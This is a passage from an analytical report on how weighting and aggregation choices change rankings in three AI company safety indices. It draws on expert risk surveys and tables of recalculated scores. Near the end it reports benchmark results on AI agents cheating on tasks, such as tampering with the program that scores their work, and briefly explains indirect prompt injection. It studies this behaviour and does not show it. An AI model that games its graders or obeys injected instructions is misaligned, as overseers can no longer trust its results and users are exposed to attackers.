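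Averaging makes sense when reviewers have roughly the same view and differ because of small errors of judgement, but it hides the most important information when they belong to separate camps. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts, many of whom had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Discussion might reduce disagreement that comes from unfamiliarity, but it is unlikely to remove disagreement about values. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues still differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were after three rounds of exchanging reasons.

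Estimates of extinction risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Under the assumptions in the expected-harm example, that range corresponds to weights on existential risk mitigation from 0% to 57%.

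Experts still disagree in more recent surveys. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

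The choice of respondents can affect the answer more than the choice of method. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of existential risk of 50.5% before the talks began. These people had chosen to attend, and their question was worded slightly differently from the one for researchers, but a panel of reviewers recruited at such events would still be very unusual. AI models would be a poor substitute because using them as a panel would suggest a level of agreement that human experts do not share. When Kauk put the question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, probably in part because the models had learned from published surveys.

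People who estimate the risk as high do not always favour giving it a heavy weight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dan Hendrycks's estimate as above 80%, yet Hendrycks criticised AI Lab Watch for concentrating too much on rogue AI. People who agree that the risk is high can still disagree about its source and what companies should do about it.

The combined weight also depends on whether the builder averages the experts' weights or their probabilities. In the expected-harm example, an expert who puts the risk at 0.2% would choose a weight of 15% for existential risk mitigation, and one who puts it at 5% would choose 51%. Averaging those weights gives 33%, while averaging the probabilities gives a risk of 2.6% and therefore a weight of 47%. Averaging the probabilities is better when the experts disagree only about the probability, because expected harm depends on it directly. When they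 also disagree about values, the builder should calculate the ranking with each expert's weights and report how many of those rankings have each company first.

### The case for a heavy existential weight

The main argument for weighting existential risk mitigation heavily is the size of the possible loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1%, even if AI progresses slowly. That is at least 800 million deaths, or 8 million expected deaths. The smaller event, with a 62% chance of killing at least 50 people, adds only 31 expected deaths at that minimum. The real toll could be many times higher, but it would still be a small fraction of 8 million. Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas people can often correct a failure of transparency or governance later.

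The severity of existential catastrophe justifies a large effort to prevent it, but some of that effort should go into governance and transparency. If existential catastrophe were the only harm that counted, weights of 80/10/10 for mitigation, transparency and governance would imply that direct mitigation reduces the risk eight times as much as governance does. That is hard to believe when executives can overrule the people who run the safety tests. Severity alone therefore supports a heavy weight on preventing existential catastrophe, but not on the mitigation domain in particular.

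### The case for a light existential weight

Sceptics can argue that the probabilities are too uncertain to use. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because many of its questions assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Published estimates also use different definitions and time periods, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out, so comparing them can be misleading.

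However, uncertainty is a weak reason for a very low weight. Someone who is unsure whether the risk is 0.2% or 5% should not act as if it were zero, and in the expected-harm example, most of the disagreement above 5% hardly affects the weights. The objection is much stronger for someone with good reasons to put the risk far below 0.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario with a risk below 0.01%, which it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. At that level, existential risk mitigation would get only about 1% of the weight, unless the builder also considered the catastrophe far more than 100 times as bad as other harms.

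A better argument for a light weight is that nobody knows which practices work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that new AI safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers doubted that studying a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention." A heavy weight could then lead companies to spend money on measures that look good but do little.

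This is the most serious objection, but it also applies to the other domains. Nobody has measured how much a risk committee or a published test result reduces the chance of extinction. If direct mitigation, governance and transparency all prove half as effective as the builder assumed, the weights stay the same. The objection justifies a lower weight on existential risk mitigation only if the evidence for direct measures is weaker than that for governance and transparency. That may be true for controls on scheming models, but it is less likely for protection against the theft of model parameters. The builder can partly address this by giving well-tested measures more weight within the domain.

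Others worry that giving existential risk a heavy weight neglects harm that is already happening. For example, OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues had a wide range of concerns. When asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included the concentration of power and 22.1% included disinformation.

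Lowering the weight on existential risk mitigation would do little to make a three-domain index cover present harms, because the weight would shift to transparency and governance. A company could still score well while its chatbot harmed users. People who want those harms covered should ask for a fourth domain, and an index builder who leaves them out should say in the title that the score concerns catastrophic risk.

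A weight of around half for existential risk mitigation seems easier to defend than 80% or 20%. It reflects the severity of the harm while still giving governance and transparency substantial weight. But this depends on direct measures being roughly as useful as the other two domains combined. There is little evidence for that, so anything from about 30% to 60% would be reasonable.

### What a published justification should contain

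The OECD asks builders of composite indicators to document and explain how they chose their weights. For this index, the explanation should start with the purpose of the score, the definition of each domain, and what scores of 0 and 100 mean. Without those endpoints, a reader can't tell what improvement in one domain would make up for losing a point in another.

The builder should publish the assumptions about probability, severity and effectiveness separately, with a source or a named person's judgement for each. It should also give any adjustment for poor evidence as a separate number. If a panel chose the weights, the builder should publish the exact question put to the panel, how it selected the members, any conflicts of interest, and each member's weights, anonymized if necessary.

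A builder can explain the choice in a short statement. For example, they could write that existential risk mitigation has a weight of 51% because they assume a 5% chance of a catastrophe 100 times as bad as all other expected harm from AI, and assume that the best direct measures would prevent a fifth of that risk. They should add that one point in this domain is worth 2.9 points on transparency, and that the weight would fall to 21% if direct measures were only a quarter as effective.

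The justification also needs a date and a rule for revising the weights. The OECD suggests keeping weights constant when the purpose is to track changes over time, and changing them when it is to set priorities. An index with both purposes could revise its weights when important new evidence appears, then recalculate earlier editions' scores with the new weights so that readers can tell whether a company changed or only the weights did.

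## How far other weights and rules would change the published rankings

Anyone choosing between a 30% and a 60% weight for existential risk mitigation also needs to know whether the choice would change any company's rank. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all publish scores or grades for separate domains, so readers can recalculate the totals under other weights. None of them published the recalculated figures below. These figures are based on rounded scores, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

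Anthropic ranks first in all three indices. Changing the weights rarely alters this in AI Lab Watch or the AI Safety Index, but a small change is enough to alter it in SaferAI's ratings. The aggregation rule matters more than the weights, because part of Anthropic's lead comes from letting high scores in some domains offset low scores in others.

### AI Lab Watch under other weights

The next table compares AI Lab Watch's published weights with four alternatives. When a column leaves out one domain, the remaining domains keep their relative weights.

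| Company | Published weights | Equal weights | Without scheming risk prevention | Without safety research | Only scheming, security and planning, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27.5 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 21.0 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI | 17.4 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| xAI | 2.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
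| Microsoft | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Equal weights keep the top three in the same order and tie Meta with xAI. These two companies have the same scores in five of the seven domains. In the other two, Meta scores 28% for safety research and 0% for sharing information about risks, and xAI scores the reverse. Meta therefore leads xAI whenever safety research has more weight than information sharing.

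Removing scheming risk prevention from the score doesn't change the order, because the companies' scores in that domain differ little, despite its 21% weight. Removing safety research moves xAI up to fourth and Meta down to sixth, almost level with Microsoft. The top three keep their order whichever single domain is removed.

Google DeepMind would overtake Anthropic if planning received more than 39% of the total weight, or scheming risk prevention more than 65%, with the other domains keeping their relative weights. If every possible set of seven weights is equally likely, Anthropic leads in 91% of them. OpenAI could pass Google DeepMind more easily, if the weight on information sharing rose from 8% to about 23%.

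The weights that favour Google DeepMind are plausible. Someone who thinks the main danger is losing control of a very capable model might count only scheming, security and planning, as in the last column. Google DeepMind then scores almost twice as high as Anthropic, and Microsoft passes OpenAI because of a single point for planning. But the highest total in that column is 13%, so the column mostly shows that all seven companies were badly prepared in July 2025.

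### SaferAI's narrow lead

SaferAI gives each of its four domains 25%, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues published, Anthropic leads by 14 points on risk governance and 3 on risk treatment. OpenAI leads by 6 on risk identification and 7 on risk analysis and evaluation. If governance has weight g and the other three domains share the rest equally, the two companies tie when:

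14g = (1 − g) × (6 + 7 − 3) / 3

The solution is g = 19.2%, so Anthropic leads only if governance has more than that share of the weight. OpenAI would also lead if risk analysis and evaluation had more than 34%, or risk identification more than 36%. Anthropic leads in 57% of all possible sets of four weights.

A builder could reasonably give governance a weight above or below 19%. Good governance makes a company more likely to keep its other promises, which supports a high weight, but a committee can't act on a danger the company never identified, which supports a lower one. The order of the first two companies depends on this choice, and SaferAI's equal weights don't show which choice is better.

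The way SaferAI divides its domains has a similar effect. If it merged risk identification with risk analysis and kept equal weights for the three resulting domains, Anthropic would lead by 3.5 points. If it merged risk treatment with governance instead, OpenAI would lead by 1.5 points. Neither merger would change the score on any criterion.

Third place also depends on the weight given to governance. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, stays ahead of Meta only if that weight is more than about 14%. If SaferAI dropped governance, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie for third at 23.3% and G42 would fall to fifth with 19.7%.

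### The AI Safety Index under other weights

The Future of Life Institute's report gives each company's domain results as letter grades, so scores recalculated from them are approximate and a little too low. These scores show large gaps between companies fairly reliably, but they can't show which company is ahead when the gap is small, as it is between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The next table shows the institute's index with its six equally weighted domains, the same index without current harms, and three versions that use only existential safety, information sharing and governance. The weights for these three domains are listed in that order, and the 54/16/30 weights come from an invented reviewer's pairwise comparisons.

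| Company | Published score | Six equal domains, from letters | Without current harms | 33/33/33 | 54/16/30 | 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.53 | 2.13 | 1.67 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
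| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The top four keep their order in every column. Changing the weights, including the weight on existential safety, would never reorder the top three, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's.

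OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment had more weight. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has the higher unrounded score in that domain and Anthropic has the higher score in the other five. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is less than 0.4 grade points. To offset Anthropic's leads elsewhere, risk assessment would need at least 57% of the weight, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally.

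The weights affect the grades much more than the rankings. When the weight on existential safety rises from a third of the three-domain total to 80%, Anthropic falls from a C+ to a D+ and Meta from a D- to an F. This matters to anyone who uses a cut-off, such as a buyer who refuses to deal with companies below a C. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores also shrinks from 0.53 to 0.16, because they have the same letter grade for existential safety.

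The definition of the existential domain affects scores about as much as its weight does. The institute's existential safety domain is narrower than existential risk mitigation. Replacing its score with the average of the scores for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety raises Anthropic's score at 80/10/10 from 1.67 to 2.31, which is a C+ again, and Meta's from 0.26 to 1.06. A builder could therefore announce a very heavy weight on existential risk and offset most of its effect by defining the domain broadly.

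Leaving out a domain can also change who ranks fifth. Without current harms, xAI would probably rise from seventh to fifth, passing Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because it has an F in that domain and they each have a C-. The result is uncertain because an F can stand for any average below 0.7. xAI would definitely pass both companies if its unrounded score for current harms was less than about 0.3, but if the score was higher, the order would depend on decimals that the letter grades don't show.

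The lower half of the ranking was even less stable in the previous edition. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud between 1.17 and 0.98. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. The domain weights were the same in both editions, so they can't explain these moves, but two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined.

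Even the order of the top three depended more on the weights in December. Google DeepMind had a C for current harms and OpenAI had a C-, so a weight of more than about 60% on that domain would have put Google DeepMind second. A builder who finds that one company dominates another therefore has to check whether that still holds in the next edition.

### Rules that limit offsetting

The next table shows the top two companies in each index under a weighted average, a geometric mean and the lowest-score rule. Both averages use the published weights.

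| Index | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Lowest domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | Anthropic 27.5, Google DeepMind 21.0 | Anthropic 15.1, Google DeepMind 14.4 | Google DeepMind 4, Anthropic 3 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Anthropic 34.3, OpenAI 33.3 | OpenAI 33.0, Anthropic 32.4 | OpenAI 28, Anthropic 21 |
| AI Safety Index, from letters | Anthropic 2.55, OpenAI 2.10 | Anthropic 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 | Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+ |

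Anthropic leads every index under a weighted average, but when companies are ranked by their lowest domain score, it is not the sole leader in any. In AI Lab Watch, its strong results for risk assessment and safety research offset its scores of 3% on both scheming and security. In SaferAI's ratings, its 49% for governance offsets its 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, where OpenAI has 28%. Readers who think a company is only as safe as its weakest domain would therefore rank these companies differently from readers who use the weighted average, even if they agree on every weight.

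Anthropic's lowest score in AI Lab Watch is only one point below Google DeepMind's. Because the scores are one person's judgement, that gap is too small to show that the weighted average is wrong. A single point can also decide the order under the geometric mean. If Anthropic had scored 2% instead of 3% on scheming, its geometric mean would have dropped from 15.1 to 13.9, behind Google DeepMind's. The same change would have lowered its weighted average by 0.2.

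Zeros cause more trouble, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. OpenAI scores 0% on security and planning in AI Lab Watch, so it ties with DeepSeek at zero, although OpenAI's weighted average is 11 times as high. In the AI Safety Index, all six companies with an F for existential safety get a geometric mean of zero, so Meta and Mistral tie even though their published scores differ by almost a whole grade point. The lowest-score rule also produces ties, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and every other company an F.

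The institute could calculate the geometric mean from its unrounded scores, which may be above zero for some of those six companies. But the result would depend heavily on a very small number. Meta's geometric mean would be about 0.80 if the unrounded score behind its F were 0.1, and about 0.96 if it were 0.3. That difference could arise from one of five reviewers giving a D instead of an F. A geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for this index while most companies fail its most important domain.

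### Minimum scores

Mushkani recommends minimum scores, which avoid the problem with zeros. A company that falls below the minimum in any domain fails, and the companies that pass are still ranked by average score.

The level of the minimum can matter more than the weights. Under the institute's letter grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pass a minimum of D. Raising it to D+ excludes Google DeepMind, and raising it to C- excludes every company. In SaferAI's ratings, only Anthropic and OpenAI reach 20% in all four domains. At 25%, only OpenAI passes, which excludes the company with the highest total. In AI Lab Watch, only Google DeepMind meets a minimum of 4%, and no company meets 5%.

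A builder who sets the minimum after seeing the scores could therefore choose the winners. It is better to decide first what every company must do, such as publish a safety framework or give someone the power to stop a release, and then set the minimum at the score that practice earns. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar approach to models' safeguards. Its minimum standard includes only defences that developers already use, and meeting it does not certify a model as secure.

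Minimums also mean that errors near the boundary can have serious consequences. Google DeepMind's D for existential safety means its average was at least 1.0 but below the 1.3 needed for a D+. If five reviewers graded the domain, one of them could have closed most of that gap by giving a C+ instead of a D. Under a minimum of D+, that one judgement might decide whether a government agency could buy from the company. An evaluator could reduce this risk by asking more reviewers to look at any company that falls just short.

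A pass mark also discards information about the companies that fail. Meta and Mistral would both fall short of a minimum of D, even though Meta has published a safety framework and Mistral hasn't. Publishing the average beside the pass or fail result would show that difference and give a failing company credit for partial improvement.

### Where the indices disagree

Five companies appear in all three indices:

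| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | SaferAI's ratings | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 5% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | 3% | 16% | 0.65 |

The indices put Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the same order. Their rankings differ only on Google DeepMind, which comes second of the five in AI Lab Watch, third in the AI Safety Index and fourth in SaferAI's ratings.

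AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because they assess different things, as Stelling and colleagues argue. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 16.4 points in AI Lab Watch, and 11.5 of those points come from risk assessment and safety research, which SaferAI counts only if they appear in a company's safety framework. AI Lab Watch's weights can't explain the disagreement, because Google DeepMind outscores Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's domains.

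Scope only partly explains why SaferAI and the AI Safety Index disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's index grades safety frameworks as a separate domain, and its reviewers placed Google DeepMind above Meta there too, with a C against a C- in July 2026. The gap was a full grade, C+ against D+, in the December 2025 edition, which used evidence from closer to the time of SaferAI's assessment.

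The two groups therefore seem to have judged the same kind of document differently. They agree on at least one of Meta's strengths. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, and the institute also praised Meta's detail on risk identification and threats in its summary. The institute's reviewers may have thought less of the rest of Meta's framework, or minded Google DeepMind's vague wording less than SaferAI did.

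The reviewers may also have used different weights. In SaferAI's scores, Google DeepMind beats Meta only on risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. It would overtake Meta overall if that domain had more than 32% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally. Reviewers who care most about safeguards could therefore rank Google DeepMind above Meta while accepting all of SaferAI's scores. But a seven-point lead in one of four domains is too small to explain a difference of a full grade, so differences in measurement probably account for most of the December gap.

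The disagreement about Google DeepMind and OpenAI is harder to explain. AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind ahead by 3.6 points, 2.7 of which come from its better score for safety research. Google DeepMind also leads on scheming, security and planning. These four domains have 53% of the weight in AI Lab Watch, while the nearest equivalent in the AI Safety Index, existential safety, has 16.7%. However, giving existential safety more weight would not put Google DeepMind ahead in the AI Safety Index, because OpenAI has the better grade in that domain too.

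In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning and OpenAI 0%. The institute gave both a D for existential safety that December and only later put OpenAI ahead. The remaining possible explanations are that OpenAI's preparation improved in the meantime or that the reviewers looked for different things. In SaferAI's ratings, by contrast, OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind in all four domains, so changing the weights would not reverse their order.

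Changing the weights alone makes very little difference in these comparisons, as Berg and colleagues found for ESG ratings. The clearest exception is Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings, which a change of six percentage points in one weight would reverse.

### Practice scores and model behaviour

All three indices mainly score what companies do and say. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, instead measures how models behave. It reports results separately for each of its 17 benchmarks. The reward hacking benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work.

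Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from those two companies. The next table compares some of the results with the companies' scores in the AI Safety Index:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% each; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
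| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

Ranking the companies by their best models gives the same order as the AI Safety Index, except that OpenAI and Anthropic change places. This is mildly encouraging for the practice scores, since most of these models came out after the institute finished collecting evidence in June. But four companies are too few to show that better practices cause better behaviour, and the companies with the highest practice scores may simply have more money and staff to improve their models.

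OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is also less certain than it looks, because the benchmark has only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

The differences between one company's models are often larger than the differences between companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan reported on two models from the Gemini 4 family within a week of each other, and their results differed by more than ten percentage points. A company has one governance score however many models it sells, so a buyer who wants to know how a particular model behaves needs results for that model.

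The order also depends on which behaviour the buyer cares about. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the strongest against it, according to Faisal. A buyer whose agents read a lot of outside material might therefore prefer a Gemini model that cheats more often to a rival that attackers can hijack more easily. Anyone who combined the 17 benchmarks into one score would have to decide how much weight to give resistance to attack relative to cheating.

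If the institute added model behaviour as a seventh domain with the same weight as the others, OpenAI would need to beat Anthropic in it by 2.28 grade points to match Anthropic's overall score. That is about the difference between an A and a C-. Cheating rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, with such wide margins of error, would hardly justify so large a gap in grades.
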